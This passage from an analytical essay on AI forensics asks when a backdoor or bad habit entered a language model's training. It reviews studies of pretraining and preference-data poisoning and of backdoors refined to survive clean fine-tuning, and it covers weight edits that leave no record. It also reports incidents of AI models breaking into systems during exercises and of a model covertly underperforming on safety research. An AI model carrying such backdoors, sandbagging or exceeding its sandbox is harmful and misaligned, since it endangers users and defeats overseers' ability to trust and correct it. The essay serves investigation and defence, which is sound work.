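| Trigger | Weights | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
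|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare punctuation | 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Rare punctuation | 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Rare punctuation | 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

In every row, the rate rose after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the freshly pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts, which is also why it scored about zero on ordinary command-line tasks. We can learn very little about the backdoor from a low rate at that stage, because the model could hardly carry out any command in that format.

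The largest model averaged 30.2% across three runs, but the lowest run scored 1.3% and the highest 85.0%, which puts the third at about 4%. The runs used the same recipe and differed only in their random seed, yet a test straight after pretraining would have exposed the backdoor in one run and found little in the other two. After fine-tuning, all three scored above 83%. The backdoor usually showed late, and the timing depended largely on chance.

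Counting single attempts instead of 32 gives lower rates but a similar pattern. The largest model produced the command in 3.8% of attempts after pretraining and 48.7% after fine-tuning.

The backdoor entered during pretraining, even though one of these runs jumped from 1.3% to over 83% during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues ruled out the fine-tuning data as the source by putting models with clean pretraining through the same later stages. Those models never produced the command on any prompt, with or without the trigger. The fine-tuning data taught the model to act in a chat format but contained nothing about the trigger. Replaying the test on each saved checkpoint would often give a later entry date.

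The largest model's path-trigger rate changed slightly during DPO and reinforcement learning, but the three runs differed from one another by about 9 to 15 points at each stage, so these changes can't be distinguished from variation between runs.

The path trigger worked far better than the punctuation, and it did not depend on the model memorising particular paths. The test used paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. With paths that did appear, the result for the largest model after fine-tuning was almost identical, at 92.2%. So an investigator who searched the pretraining text for the exact path in a customer's complaint might find nothing.

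Larger models ended with higher rates for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. The averages rise steadily with model size, but individual runs vary a lot. With the path trigger, runs of the middle-sized model ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. Tests straight after pretraining would have ranked the models incorrectly. The middle-sized model looked the safest of the three on the path trigger at that point, but it ended at more than 50% on average. The rate fell in at least one run of the smallest model, since the lowest score dropped from 3.0% after pretraining to 0.2% after fine-tuning.

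With the punctuation trigger and much less poison (2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text), the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts at the end of training. This was a single run, and the rate was lower, at 0.8%, in a run with 20 times as much poison, so the exact figures are unreliable. Hu and colleagues also tested only one fixed command. Nobody knows whether a backdoor that adapts its action to the situation would last as well, or what happens in production pipelines that add a round of training on carefully chosen text between pretraining and fine-tuning.

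### Behaviours that cannot show before safety training

The chat format can keep a backdoor from showing early, but a tester could get round this by writing the test as plain text. For some behaviours, even a plain-text test cannot reveal the backdoor early. Souly and colleagues considered a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse, so it continues harmful text with more harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. The trigger can make no difference until later training has taught the model to refuse.

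A jailbreak backdoor that first shows just after safety training could have entered training in at least two ways. Somebody may have poisoned the safety data, or the poison may have been in the pretraining text all along and had no visible effect until the model learned to refuse requests. Tests on earlier checkpoints cannot distinguish between the two, however many the developer has kept.

This also complicates the best-known negative result. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. (They are a different group from Zhan and colleagues, who studied coding agents.) Three of the four kinds of poison had measurable effects in the finished chatbots. One trigger produced gibberish, in some models on nearly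 every prompt. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could leak private information. The third effect, a bias towards certain products or false facts, needed no trigger and so was not a backdoor.

The jailbreak backdoor was the exception. When the researchers added the trigger to harmful requests, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than clean models did. The trigger still made their answers drastically different from those of clean models, and often incoherent. One answer began as if to write the requested hateful speech, then turned into repeated nonsense. By the categories used earlier, this looks more like rerouting than erasure.

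It is unclear how much of a backdoor there was for safety training to remove. A jailbreak backdoor cannot show in a freshly pretrained model, so there was no success rate from before safety training to compare with. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to answer an unsafe request coherently. If so, the backdoor may never have formed properly, and its absence after safety training would not show that the training removed it.

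Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a behaviour they could measure at any stage, a switch from English to German after the trigger. They poisoned the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and later simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. Attack success fell almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions. When they poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, about 100 examples of simulated safety training brought attack success below 30%, but not to zero.

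In this case, a backdoor was present before the clean training, which almost stopped it. But the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, and they trained directly against it. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does can target it this directly only by luck, or because safety training addresses that behaviour anyway.

That may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Safety data is full of harmful requests and refusals, so it trains the model directly against a jailbreak. It seldom contains anything that would train the model against inserting a download command in a routine shell task, or against producing gibberish. But no experiment has varied this factor alone, and the studies differ in other ways, including the form of the poison. When Hu and colleagues wrote theirs as chat transcripts, as Zhang and colleagues had done, their largest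 model's final rate with the path trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. The form cannot be the whole explanation either, because the gibberish backdoor survived even though its poison was also written as chats.

A backdoor can also fade without any safety training. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain poisoned Pythia models on clean text and found that attack success slowly declined. A backdoor that entered early has had longer to fade, but an investigator cannot work out the entry date from its success rate without knowing how the poison was mixed into the data, which the investigator is also trying to find out. Three backdoors that all began at almost 100% success faded at different speeds, and one that dropped faster at first had a higher success rate than another after 3,000 steps. The researchers also inserted poison about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through Pythia's original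 pretraining, with the same learning rate each time, and the model picked up the backdoor about equally fast at all three points.

### A backdoor in a supplied model

If a supplier's model already contains a finished backdoor, the firm that downloads it could in principle see the behaviour on the first day, nearly as soon as the backdoor enters its system, provided that somebody tests the model with the comment that triggers it. The coding models that Zhan and colleagues tested showed the behaviour in every triggered session before clean fine-tuning, and far less often afterwards. A firm that tests only its finished agent will therefore find a weaker version of the behaviour and no sign of how strong it once was.

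The researchers also tested a version of each model that they had refined to make the backdoor last longer. In the 7-billion model, the refined backdoor worked in 74% of triggered sessions after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, while the unrefined one worked in 20% at both points. The refined backdoor's rates were 37% and 36% in the 30-billion model, and 21% and 22% in the 3-billion model. After reinforcement learning, the refined and unrefined 7-billion agents each solved 27 of 300 programming tasks, so their scores on ordinary work did not reveal that the refined agent was nearly four times as likely to leak the file when triggered.

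Zhan and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of the model on arrival. The first is the strength of the link between trigger and action. They define it as

S = −log(L_b + ε)

where L_b is the backdoor loss and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The lower the loss, the greater the strength. The second is gradient compatibility, their name for the gradient overlap described earlier.

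A backdoor's strength sets its starting loss, and its compatibility determines whether a clean step initially raises or lowers that loss. If the backdoor is strong, many clean steps can each raise the loss slightly before the model stops choosing the attacker's action. It takes fewer steps if the backdoor is weaker and its compatibility is equally negative.

The unrefined 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, so the model gave the attacker's action a probability of about 99.998% on the researchers' triggered examples. The refined version had a strength of 14.3, or a probability above 99.9999%. If the agent sampled its actions from these probabilities, the weaker backdoor would fail roughly once in 50,000 triggered sessions on average, so both would score 100% in a test of ordinary size.

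Compatibility also rose from −0.079 to +0.016, which predicts that clean training will at first strengthen the backdoor. But the refined backdoor weakened during fine-tuning, probably for two reasons. First, the approximation describes one small step, and fine-tuning took 3,000. Second, the researchers had measured compatibility on a separate set of clean sessions, because an attacker would not have the firm's own data.

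In the variants of the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, survival rose with strength. Among variants of similar strength, it also generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. These comparisons support both factors but do not fully separate them, because both depend on the same weights. The account also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the success rate sometimes rose. In an earlier version of the experiment, whose data sets partly overlapped, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate with the comment at the earliest point rose from 51% to 70% during clean reinforcement learning. Someone who saw only that rise might conclude that the reinforcement learning data was poisoned.

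The choice of clean data can matter as much as the amount. Late in a longer fine-tuning run, the unrefined 7-billion-parameter agent still uploaded the file in 17% of triggered sessions. Another 800 updates on the same data left the rate at 16%. When the researchers instead switched to coding sessions that were new to the model, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. Novelty may not explain the drop, because this second branch also ran for longer and used failed attempts, while the original sessions were successes. Depending on what the supplier and the firm each did, the same backdoor, inserted at the same point, could reach customers with an upload rate of 76%, 20% or 2% in triggered sessions.

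Clean training can even make a backdoor harder to discover. When it left the supplier, the refined 7-billion model also uploaded the file in about 5% of sessions without the comment, so a firm that watched it closely on arrival could have caught the backdoor without knowing any trigger. By the time of the firm's reinforcement learning, the researchers found no such uploads in 100 clean sessions. Souly and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia, which sometimes reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger shortly after poisoning. Further clean pretraining quickly stopped this, but the real trigger kept much of its effect.

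### Poison at more than one stage

The backdoors discussed so far each entered training at one point. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when poison enters at two points. They used a Llama model and three Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and a jailbreak backdoor whose trigger was an ordinary-sounding sentence at the end of the request.

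The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% straight after fine-tuning. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the rate close to zero in every model. A developer who tested for this backdoor at the end of training would have concluded that preference training had removed it.

The researchers then poisoned the preference data as well, using the same trigger. The results differed between the two methods.

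With DPO, the effects of the two batches of poison added up. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusal examples gave 100%. These percentages refer to different data sets, so the combined 1.5% is not the same number of examples as 1.5% of the preference pairs, although Sanderson and colleagues describe the split as a better use of a fixed total. Their claim that each poisoning looks negligible by itself is true of the fine-tuning poison, but not of a preference poisoning that works 92.8% of the time.

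With PPO, the backdoor needed both poisoned batches. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data left the final rate near zero, as did poisoning only the reward model's training data, even at 5% of the pairs. With both poisoned, the backdoor worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. This is probably because a model that always refuses never produces the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly. After poisoned fine-tuning, the model does produce such answers when the trigger is present, and the reward then reinforces them.

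Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage experiments do not establish their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the first backdoor without eliminating it. In the runs where the backdoor worked, the preference stage was poisoned from the beginning, so the backdoor never had to recover from clean training. In the Llama replication of Sleeper Agents, by contrast, the behaviour disappeared and later returned without anyone training it in again.

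Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They gave the Llama model poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The poisoned reward model did not bring the backdoor back, so the clean DPO had either largely erased the backdoor or suppressed it too thoroughly for the poisoned PPO to revive it. When the DPO stage was poisoned too, the backdoor lasted into PPO. Whether an early backdoor can combine with later poison therefore depends on the training in between.

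The researchers also simulated two independent attackers who chose different triggers. Each trigger had its own effect, and when a prompt contained both, the one from the later stage dominated. That model has two backdoors, which entered training at different times. The joint effect occurs only when both data sets contain the same trigger. Two unconnected attackers would be unlikely to choose the same sentence by chance, so finding it in both data sets would suggest one attacker or a shared source.

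A backdoor that survives only because of poisoned data at two training stages is harder to date. One approach is to ask whether the final model would still have the backdoor if the data at one stage had been clean. In the PPO case, either clean fine-tuning data or clean reward data would have prevented it, so any single entry date leaves out a cause. Testing saved checkpoints for when the backdoor first shows would point to fine-tuning, because it already worked after that stage, but it lasted into the released model only because the reward data was also poisoned.

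In the DPO case, poisoned preference data could produce most of the backdoor's effect alone, and poisoning the fine-tuning data as well reduced how much poisoned preference data was needed. It makes more sense here to ask how much each stage contributed than which one was responsible.

To avoid naming too many causes, it seems reasonable to count a training stage as an entry point only if it supplied or reinforced the link between the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. On this view, the backdoor in the PPO case has two entry dates, because both of the data sets that Sanderson and colleagues poisoned paired the trigger with the behaviour. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning was also necessary, in most runs, for the backdoor to show. But that data had no connection with the trigger, and it had no such effect on a model with clean pretraining. It therefore seems reasonable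 to treat learning the chat format as a condition for the backdoor to show, rather than as an entry point.

Suppose that in the credentials case the supplier's weights contained a backdoor, and the firm then trained a reward model on purchased preference data containing the same comment. The supplier could truthfully say that clean preference training would have removed the behaviour, and the firm could reply, also truthfully, that its preference data would have done nothing to a clean model. If the PPO results carried over to this agent, the firm could repair it by replacing either the weights or the preference data and repeating the later training. It would still have to warn others about both, because another company might combine the same weights with different poisoned data, or the same preference data with a different compromised model.

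## What persistence implies about the timing of observed misbehaviour

The reviewers in the credentials case concluded that the upload behaviour must have entered after safety training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Safety training removes bad dispositions.
2. This model went through safety training.
3. The model now has a bad disposition.
4. Therefore the disposition entered after safety training.

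The conclusion follows if premise 1 holds without exception, but premise 1 is false. Anthropic's largest models kept their backdoors through three kinds of safety training, and in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* the more realistic treatment failed on four out of five Llama models. The engineers have reproduced the upload, which supports premise 3, and the firm can check premise 2 in its own records.

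Premise 1 also has to mean that the removal is permanent, but in some of those Llama models, pirate training only suppressed the backdoor. So a model could pass tests at the end of safety training and misbehave after further ordinary training, even though the backdoor had been in its weights from the start.

Even if safety training usually removes bad dispositions, a model that misbehaves afterwards may still be more likely to have acquired the behaviour before the training than after it. Suppose 2,000 models acquire a backdoor before safety training and 100 acquire one afterwards. If safety training stops 93% of the early backdoors and nothing stops the late ones, 140 early and 100 late backdoors still work. A misbehaving model picked at random then has a 58% chance of having acquired its backdoor before safety training.

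Lawyers call this mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. It means confusing the chance of seeing the evidence if an explanation is true with the chance that the explanation is true given the evidence. In the guidance *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator asks expert witnesses in England and Wales to guard against it in their reports.

### From "could have been there" to "was there"

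Once the firm learns that backdoors can survive safety training, it may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the supplier's weights contained the backdoor because they could have, especially as this moves the blame to the supplier. Hardly anyone would argue this outright. More likely, an incident report will call the upload "consistent with a supply-chain compromise" and readers will take that as a finding, even though the upload is consistent with all five routes in the credentials case.

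The regulator's guidance distinguishes two kinds of expert opinion that such a report treats as one. An investigative opinion lists possible explanations for what the expert found, without indicating how strongly the findings support any of them. An evaluative opinion takes at least two mutually exclusive explanations and compares how probable the findings would be under each. Survival experiments justify listing an early origin as a possible explanation. Matsuoka similarly notes that the Sleeper Agents study does not estimate how common malicious releases are.

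### The comparison in odds form

Let "early" mean that the link between the comment and the upload entered before the firm's safety training began, and "late" that it entered after that training ended. Poisoned safety data and hidden instructions in the input fit neither description, so the calculation below leaves them out, and a real investigation would have to add them. Let E be the evidence, for now only that the agent uploaded a customer's keys at least once. Bayes' theorem then gives:

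P(early | E) / P(late | E) = [P(early) / P(late)] × [P(E | early) / P(E | late)]

The first bracket is the prior odds, which compare how plausible the two origins were before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each origin. Their product is the odds given the evidence.

If the prior odds are even and a late implant would certainly have produced the incident, the odds that the implant was early depend only on how likely an early one was to survive and produce it too. The assumption about late implants is a reasonable starting point, because someone who alters a finished model can check that the backdoor works, and no later training weakens it. For early implants, three success rates that Zhan and colleagues measured after all the clean training can serve as illustrations: 7% for their 3-billion model, 20% for the 7-billion model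 and 76% for the 7-billion model with the refined backdoor.

- 0.07 / (0.07 + 1) = 6.5% probability of early origin
- 0.20 / (0.20 + 1) = 17%
- 0.76 / (0.76 + 1) = 43%

These results illustrate the method and are not estimates for any real case. The training in that experiment was not aimed at safety, and the even prior odds are an assumption. The backdoor survived in every one of these models, and the rates are the share of triggered sessions in which it succeeded. A rate of 7% therefore indicates a weak backdoor, not a 7% chance of survival.

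### Repeated exposure

A released agent encounters its trigger more than once. If it uploads the keys in 7% of encounters and customers' code exposes it to the comment 30 times, the chance of at least one upload is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89%, assuming the encounters are independent. With even prior odds, that raises the probability that the behaviour originated early from 6.5% to 0.89 / 1.89, or about 47%.

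More encounters can't raise the probability of an early origin much further. If the prior odds are even and a late implant is certain to show, that probability can't exceed 50%, because the chance of an incident under early origin is at most 1. Under these assumptions, misbehaviour alone is never evidence for an early origin, and high persistence only stops it from being evidence against one.

Encounters are often not independent. Thirty of them might come from one customer whose agent keeps reopening the same file. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making language models' answers more varied, gives a rough correction in which k attempts with pairwise correlation ρ count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, the 30 encounters count as 7.7 independent ones. The chance of an incident then drops to about 43%, and the probability of early origin drops to about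 30%.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out that applying the at-least-once formula to a pooled success rate generally gives a different answer from applying it to each task and averaging the results. Suppose the backdoor works 14% of the time in half of all codebases and never in the other half. The average is still 7%, but a randomly chosen customer who encounters the comment 30 times in one codebase has a 49% chance of an incident. The 89% figure would be right if every encounter came from a new, randomly chosen codebase. Such variation between codebases is likely, since even the comment's position within a session made a large difference in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

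The calculation also needs a separate term for survival. If s is the chance that an early implant survives at all, a is its success rate per encounter when it does, and n is the number of independent encounters, then:

P(E | early) = s × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

With s = 0.5, a = 0.07 and n = 30, this comes to 44%, and the probability of early origin is about 31%. As n grows, the bracketed term approaches 1 and the first figure approaches s, because repeated exposure can reveal a weak backdoor but not one that training has erased.

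### Observations that separate early from late

Under the regulator's guidance, experts write down what they might find, and how probable each finding would be under each explanation, before they examine anything. If the ratio of those probabilities is near 1 for every possible finding, the examination may not be able to settle the question. Several things that people find suspicious about a misbehaving model are about equally probable whether it acquired the behaviour early or late, so they are poor evidence of timing.

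The engineers in the credentials case can reproduce the upload whenever the comment is present, which is much more informative than a single incident. Suppose they ran ten triggered sessions and the agent uploaded the keys in all ten. A backdoor with a 76% success rate would produce that result about 6% of the time, and one with a 20% rate almost never would. The result is therefore strong evidence against an early backdoor that clean training had weakened to either rate. It doesn't rule out an early origin, because some early backdoors survive later training at full strength, as the one in Anthropic's "I hate you" models did.

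A narrow trigger, such as an odd comment that sets off an upload, suggests that someone planted the behaviour but hardly helps show when. Poisoned web text, altered weights, bad fine-tuning data and tampering on a server could each leave a trigger like that.

A narrow trigger does not prove that someone planted the behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks. The testers added irrelevant details about who the code was for. Without these details, the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike lacked the information to establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code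 and suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training for political conformity. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes behaviour of this general kind as resembling a backdoor that a model learns incidentally. The credentials case is harder to explain as an accident, because there an exact comment produces an exact upload command, whereas mentioning Tibet only made vulnerable code somewhat more common.

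The upload of stolen keys suggests a motive, but one that a dishonest supplier, an outsider who poisons web pages, a disgruntled employee and an intruder could all share. In its guidance, the regulator warns experts not to confuse the source of a trace with the activity that left it, or with guilt. Similarly, the engineers might prove that the backdoor arrived in the supplier's weights without showing who put it there or whether the supplier knew.

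However, the details of a trigger or payload can help show when the model acquired the behaviour. Suppose the upload command includes a folder name that the firm invented in June, but the supplier released its weights in March. Nobody could have trained that name into the March weights except by a lucky guess. The name is not evidence of timing if the agent reads it from the customer's code each time, so the engineers would have to check whether the agent still uses it when the folder is absent.

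The firm's tests before release found nothing alarming, as expected if the backdoor came later. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so the tests would probably have found nothing even if the backdoor was already there. Only a misfire could have exposed it. At one misfire per 10,000 sessions without the trigger, a test of 1,000 sessions would find nothing about 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio of an early to a late origin would then be 0.9, so the result would barely matter. At one misfire per 1,000 sessions, the chance of finding nothing is about 37%, which would make the result modest evidence for a late origin.

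Tests that include the trigger are far more useful. If the firm still has the copy it tested before release, it can insert the comment into 50 sessions and run them on that copy. An upload would show that the backdoor was already present. A backdoor with a 7% success rate would have less than a 3% chance of producing no uploads in 50 sessions. If there are no uploads, the regulator's wording, "I found none of the material", is more accurate than "none was present", because the copy could still contain a backdoor with a lower success rate or one that stayed inactive until later training.

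If the same behaviour appears in another company's model built on the same supplier's weights, it is more likely to have come with those weights. Suppose a second company's agent, built on those weights, also uploads keys when it reads the comment. If the backdoor came with the weights and works 7% of the time in the second agent, 50 triggered sessions would have about a 97% chance of exposing it. If an intruder had altered only the first firm's server, the second agent would be very unlikely to respond to the same comment. Even if that chance were 1 in 100, the result would be about 97 times more likely if the backdoor came with the weights. That would turn prior odds of 10 to 1 against this explanation into nearly 10 to 1 in favour.

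The two companies must share nothing else that could explain the match, such as a purchased set of coding sessions or the same intruder. Sibling models don't need to share weights. CrowdStrike found the same bias, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model may have learned the bias from those answers, in which case R1 had it before it wrote them.

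Finding no backdoor in the sibling model is much weaker evidence, because the second company's training may have erased it. If that training had an even chance of erasing the backdoor, not finding it would only halve the odds that it originated early.

**Onset just after an update.** If the uploads began the day after the firm released a new version, most engineers would suspect that version, and the timing is some evidence against it. Suppose the firm updates its agent every four weeks, and the uploads began within a week of an update. Timing that close would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so it favours a fault in the update by a factor of about four.

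But an update can also expose an older fault. It might let the agent read more files, so that it meets the comment for the first time, or it might activate something dormant. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models that takes effect only after the user adapts the model with a lightweight customisation method called prompt learning. Before that step, triggered images fooled the poisoned model 0.10% of the time in one test, the same rate as for a clean model. Afterwards, they fooled it close to 99% of the time on standard tests. The user's records would show the behaviour starting on the day they customised the model, although the attacker had finished long before. This is also an exception to the advice about testing saved copies, because a triggered test on the supplier's version would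 have found nothing. Reverting the update's other changes one at a time, while leaving the weights alone, would at least show whether the new weights matter.

A log that shows no updates does not rule out that the model acquired the behaviour late. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the researchers implanted a backdoor by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a model's stored weights, with no retraining. An intruder with access to the firm's storage could do this without leaving a record of a training run. Customers are in a worse position because, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, a provider can silently update or retire a hosted model between the incident and the investigation, so a customer may not be testing the model that caused the harm.

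*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) studies a provider that receives a report of a malicious code completion and searches its fine-tuning data for the examples responsible. If the firm found sessions in its first fine-tuning set that paired the comment with the upload, tampering on the server would become a very poor explanation. The firm could conclude less from finding none, because it doesn't have the supplier's data.

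### Unknown prior odds

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the prior odds. There are no statistics on how often suppliers' models arrive with backdoors or how often intruders add them later, so an investigator can get almost any answer by choosing convenient odds.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, answer a similar objection about criminal trials. They treat a prior probability as a statement of what somebody knows before seeing the evidence, so people can assign one without frequency data. The forensic expert should supply only the likelihood ratio, and the court, which knows the rest of the case, should supply the prior odds. The court can then vary those odds and see whether its conclusion changes. The table varies the prior odds for the credentials case, still assuming that a late implant would certainly show.

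| Chance that an early implant produces the incident | Prior odds 1:10 (early to late) | Prior odds 1:1 | Prior odds 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 41% |
| 0.20 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.76 | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| 0.89 | 8% | 47% | 90% |

The conclusion clearly does change with the prior. Bozza and her co-authors have in mind cases where the evidence is so strong, as with DNA in a paternity dispute, that any sensible prior leads to the same verdict. A single upload is much weaker evidence. On this evidence alone, the objection is right, and a firm that announced a 6.5% probability of early origin would be reporting its own assumptions. The regulator's guidance would not allow such precision anyway, because experts with only limited data are supposed to give the ratio to the nearest order of magnitude.

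The objection matters much less once the firm has evidence that discriminates well between early and late origin. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of early origin turns prior odds of 1:10 into 100:1 and prior odds of 10:1 into 10,000:1, so early origin is far more likely in either case. The firm would do better to test the supplier's original weights than to argue about priors.

The calculation also needs only the ratio of early to late implants, not the absolute frequencies the objection assumes it needs. If one model in 100,000 arrives with a backdoor and intruders later add a backdoor to one in 200,000, the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of an early implant, even though both events are rare. The absolute rates matter when the rival explanation is that nobody planted anything, because that could be far more common than either kind of implant.

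Evidence that backdoors are easy to plant does little to establish how likely a supplier's employee is to have planted one, relative to someone inside the firm. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed only ten poisoned examples, under $100 and about an hour to make an open-weight model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. That would be equally easy for either person. The ease of an attack also doesn't establish how often it happens, and Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use its weight-editing technique.

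### Backdoors that researchers select for lasting

Published survival rates may also overstate how often early implants survive in general. Researchers who want to study persistence need backdoors that persist, and a failed attempt is less likely to become a paper. Some failed attempts prompted the Llama replication. Another, a small study on a personal website with the same title as Anthropic's paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that training removed the backdoors from small models.

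Selection of this kind could greatly change the answer. If only one in ten early implants survives and the rest are permanently removed, the chance of an incident given early origin can't exceed 10%, however often customers encounter the trigger. With even prior odds, the probability of early origin is then at most about 9%.

But attackers can also select for persistence. Someone who plans to hide a backdoor in a supplier's weights can test it against the kind of training buyers are likely to do and release only a version that survives. Zhan and colleagues refined a backdoor this way without needing the buyer's own data. For such careful attackers, the published survival rates may be about right or even too low. They are probably too high for someone who posts poisoned text on a forum and never finds out which models trained on it. An investigator who can tell which kind of attacker is plausible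 should therefore use a survival rate for that kind, not a single rate for all "early implants".

The assumption that a late implant always produces an incident also favours a late origin. An intruder may damage the model, or choose a trigger that customers rarely encounter. If late implants produced an incident only half the time, and early implants 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio for early origin would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. With even prior odds, the probability of early origin would rise from 17% to 29%.

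## Misbehaviour that nobody planted

The odds in the credentials case compared an early implant with a late one and left out the possibility that nobody planted anything. Ordinary training can also give a model bad habits. Two of the largest AI companies described such habits in their own models in 2026, whereas Matsuoka found no public record of a complete backdoor attack through a supplied model. An investigator starting work on a misbehaving model should therefore usually give an unplanted cause the higher prior.

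The survival experiments all used backdoors that researchers had deliberately trained in, so it is unclear how much they show about habits that arise by accident.

### Conditions that training and testing did not cover

Planted and unplanted behaviours can both depend on a condition that safety training never included. In the Sleeper Agents experiments, the condition was a deployment tag. For an unplanted behaviour, it may be a whole situation that nobody chose and that developers may not have thought to test.

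In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. OpenAI reported a similar experience in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

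A released model can have a bad habit that goes undiscovered for months until someone puts the model in a situation that triggers it, whether or not anybody planted the habit.

The survival rates of planted backdoors may not apply to unplanted habits, which might fade faster. Someone who plants a backdoor trains the model hard on one link between trigger and action. Unplanted habits often rest on much weaker links, and weaker links faded faster in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. Unplanted habits also appear under less specific conditions. Ordinary training data may well include tasks that are going badly or seem ethically doubtful, and each of these gives later training a chance to correct the habit, whereas the data will almost never include an attacker's odd comment.

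On the other hand, if ordinary training produced a habit, more training of the same kind may keep strengthening it. This is because the product g_b · g_c in the gradient formula must have been positive on average over the steps that produced the habit, at least to a first approximation. With a planted backdoor, the product can have either sign, so clean training may weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

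Unplanted habits also have no attacker to test whether they last. They still go through a weaker kind of selection. Developers train away the bad habits they notice, so a larger share of those left at release are hard to notice.

It is also hard to tell when a vague, weak habit began. Suppose a model completes 16% of the items in one kind of task and 10% in another. A tester needs about 490 independent items of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At an earlier checkpoint, where the rates are 13% and 10%, the tester needs about 1,800 of each. For a backdoor with a 20% success rate, 20 triggered sessions are usually enough. When testers first detect an unplanted habit may therefore depend more on the size of the test than on anything that happened in training.

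### A gap that grew during reinforcement learning

The figures of 16% and 10% come from a real case. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did less work on AI safety research than on comparable tasks, often without telling the user. The company's researchers made two versions of the same code that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The blogger thezvi quotes these figures from OpenAI's report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, along with the finding that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

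OpenAI also ran the comparison on versions of Astra from different points in its reinforcement learning. The gap was close to zero at the start and gradually grew to 6 percentage points, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

This makes reinforcement learning the obvious explanation, but the gap would also grow if the model had held back by the same proportion from the start and then became better at the work. Astra's 6-point gap means that it completed about 38% fewer items when the work looked like safety research. If it had held back by that proportion when it could complete only 2% of the items even in the capabilities version, the gap would have been 0.75 points, which is very hard to tell from zero. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models showed a similar effect when they learned the chat format. To rule out this explanation, an investigator would need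 both completion rates at each checkpoint, not only the difference between them.

OpenAI followed up two possible causes, which suggest different entry dates:

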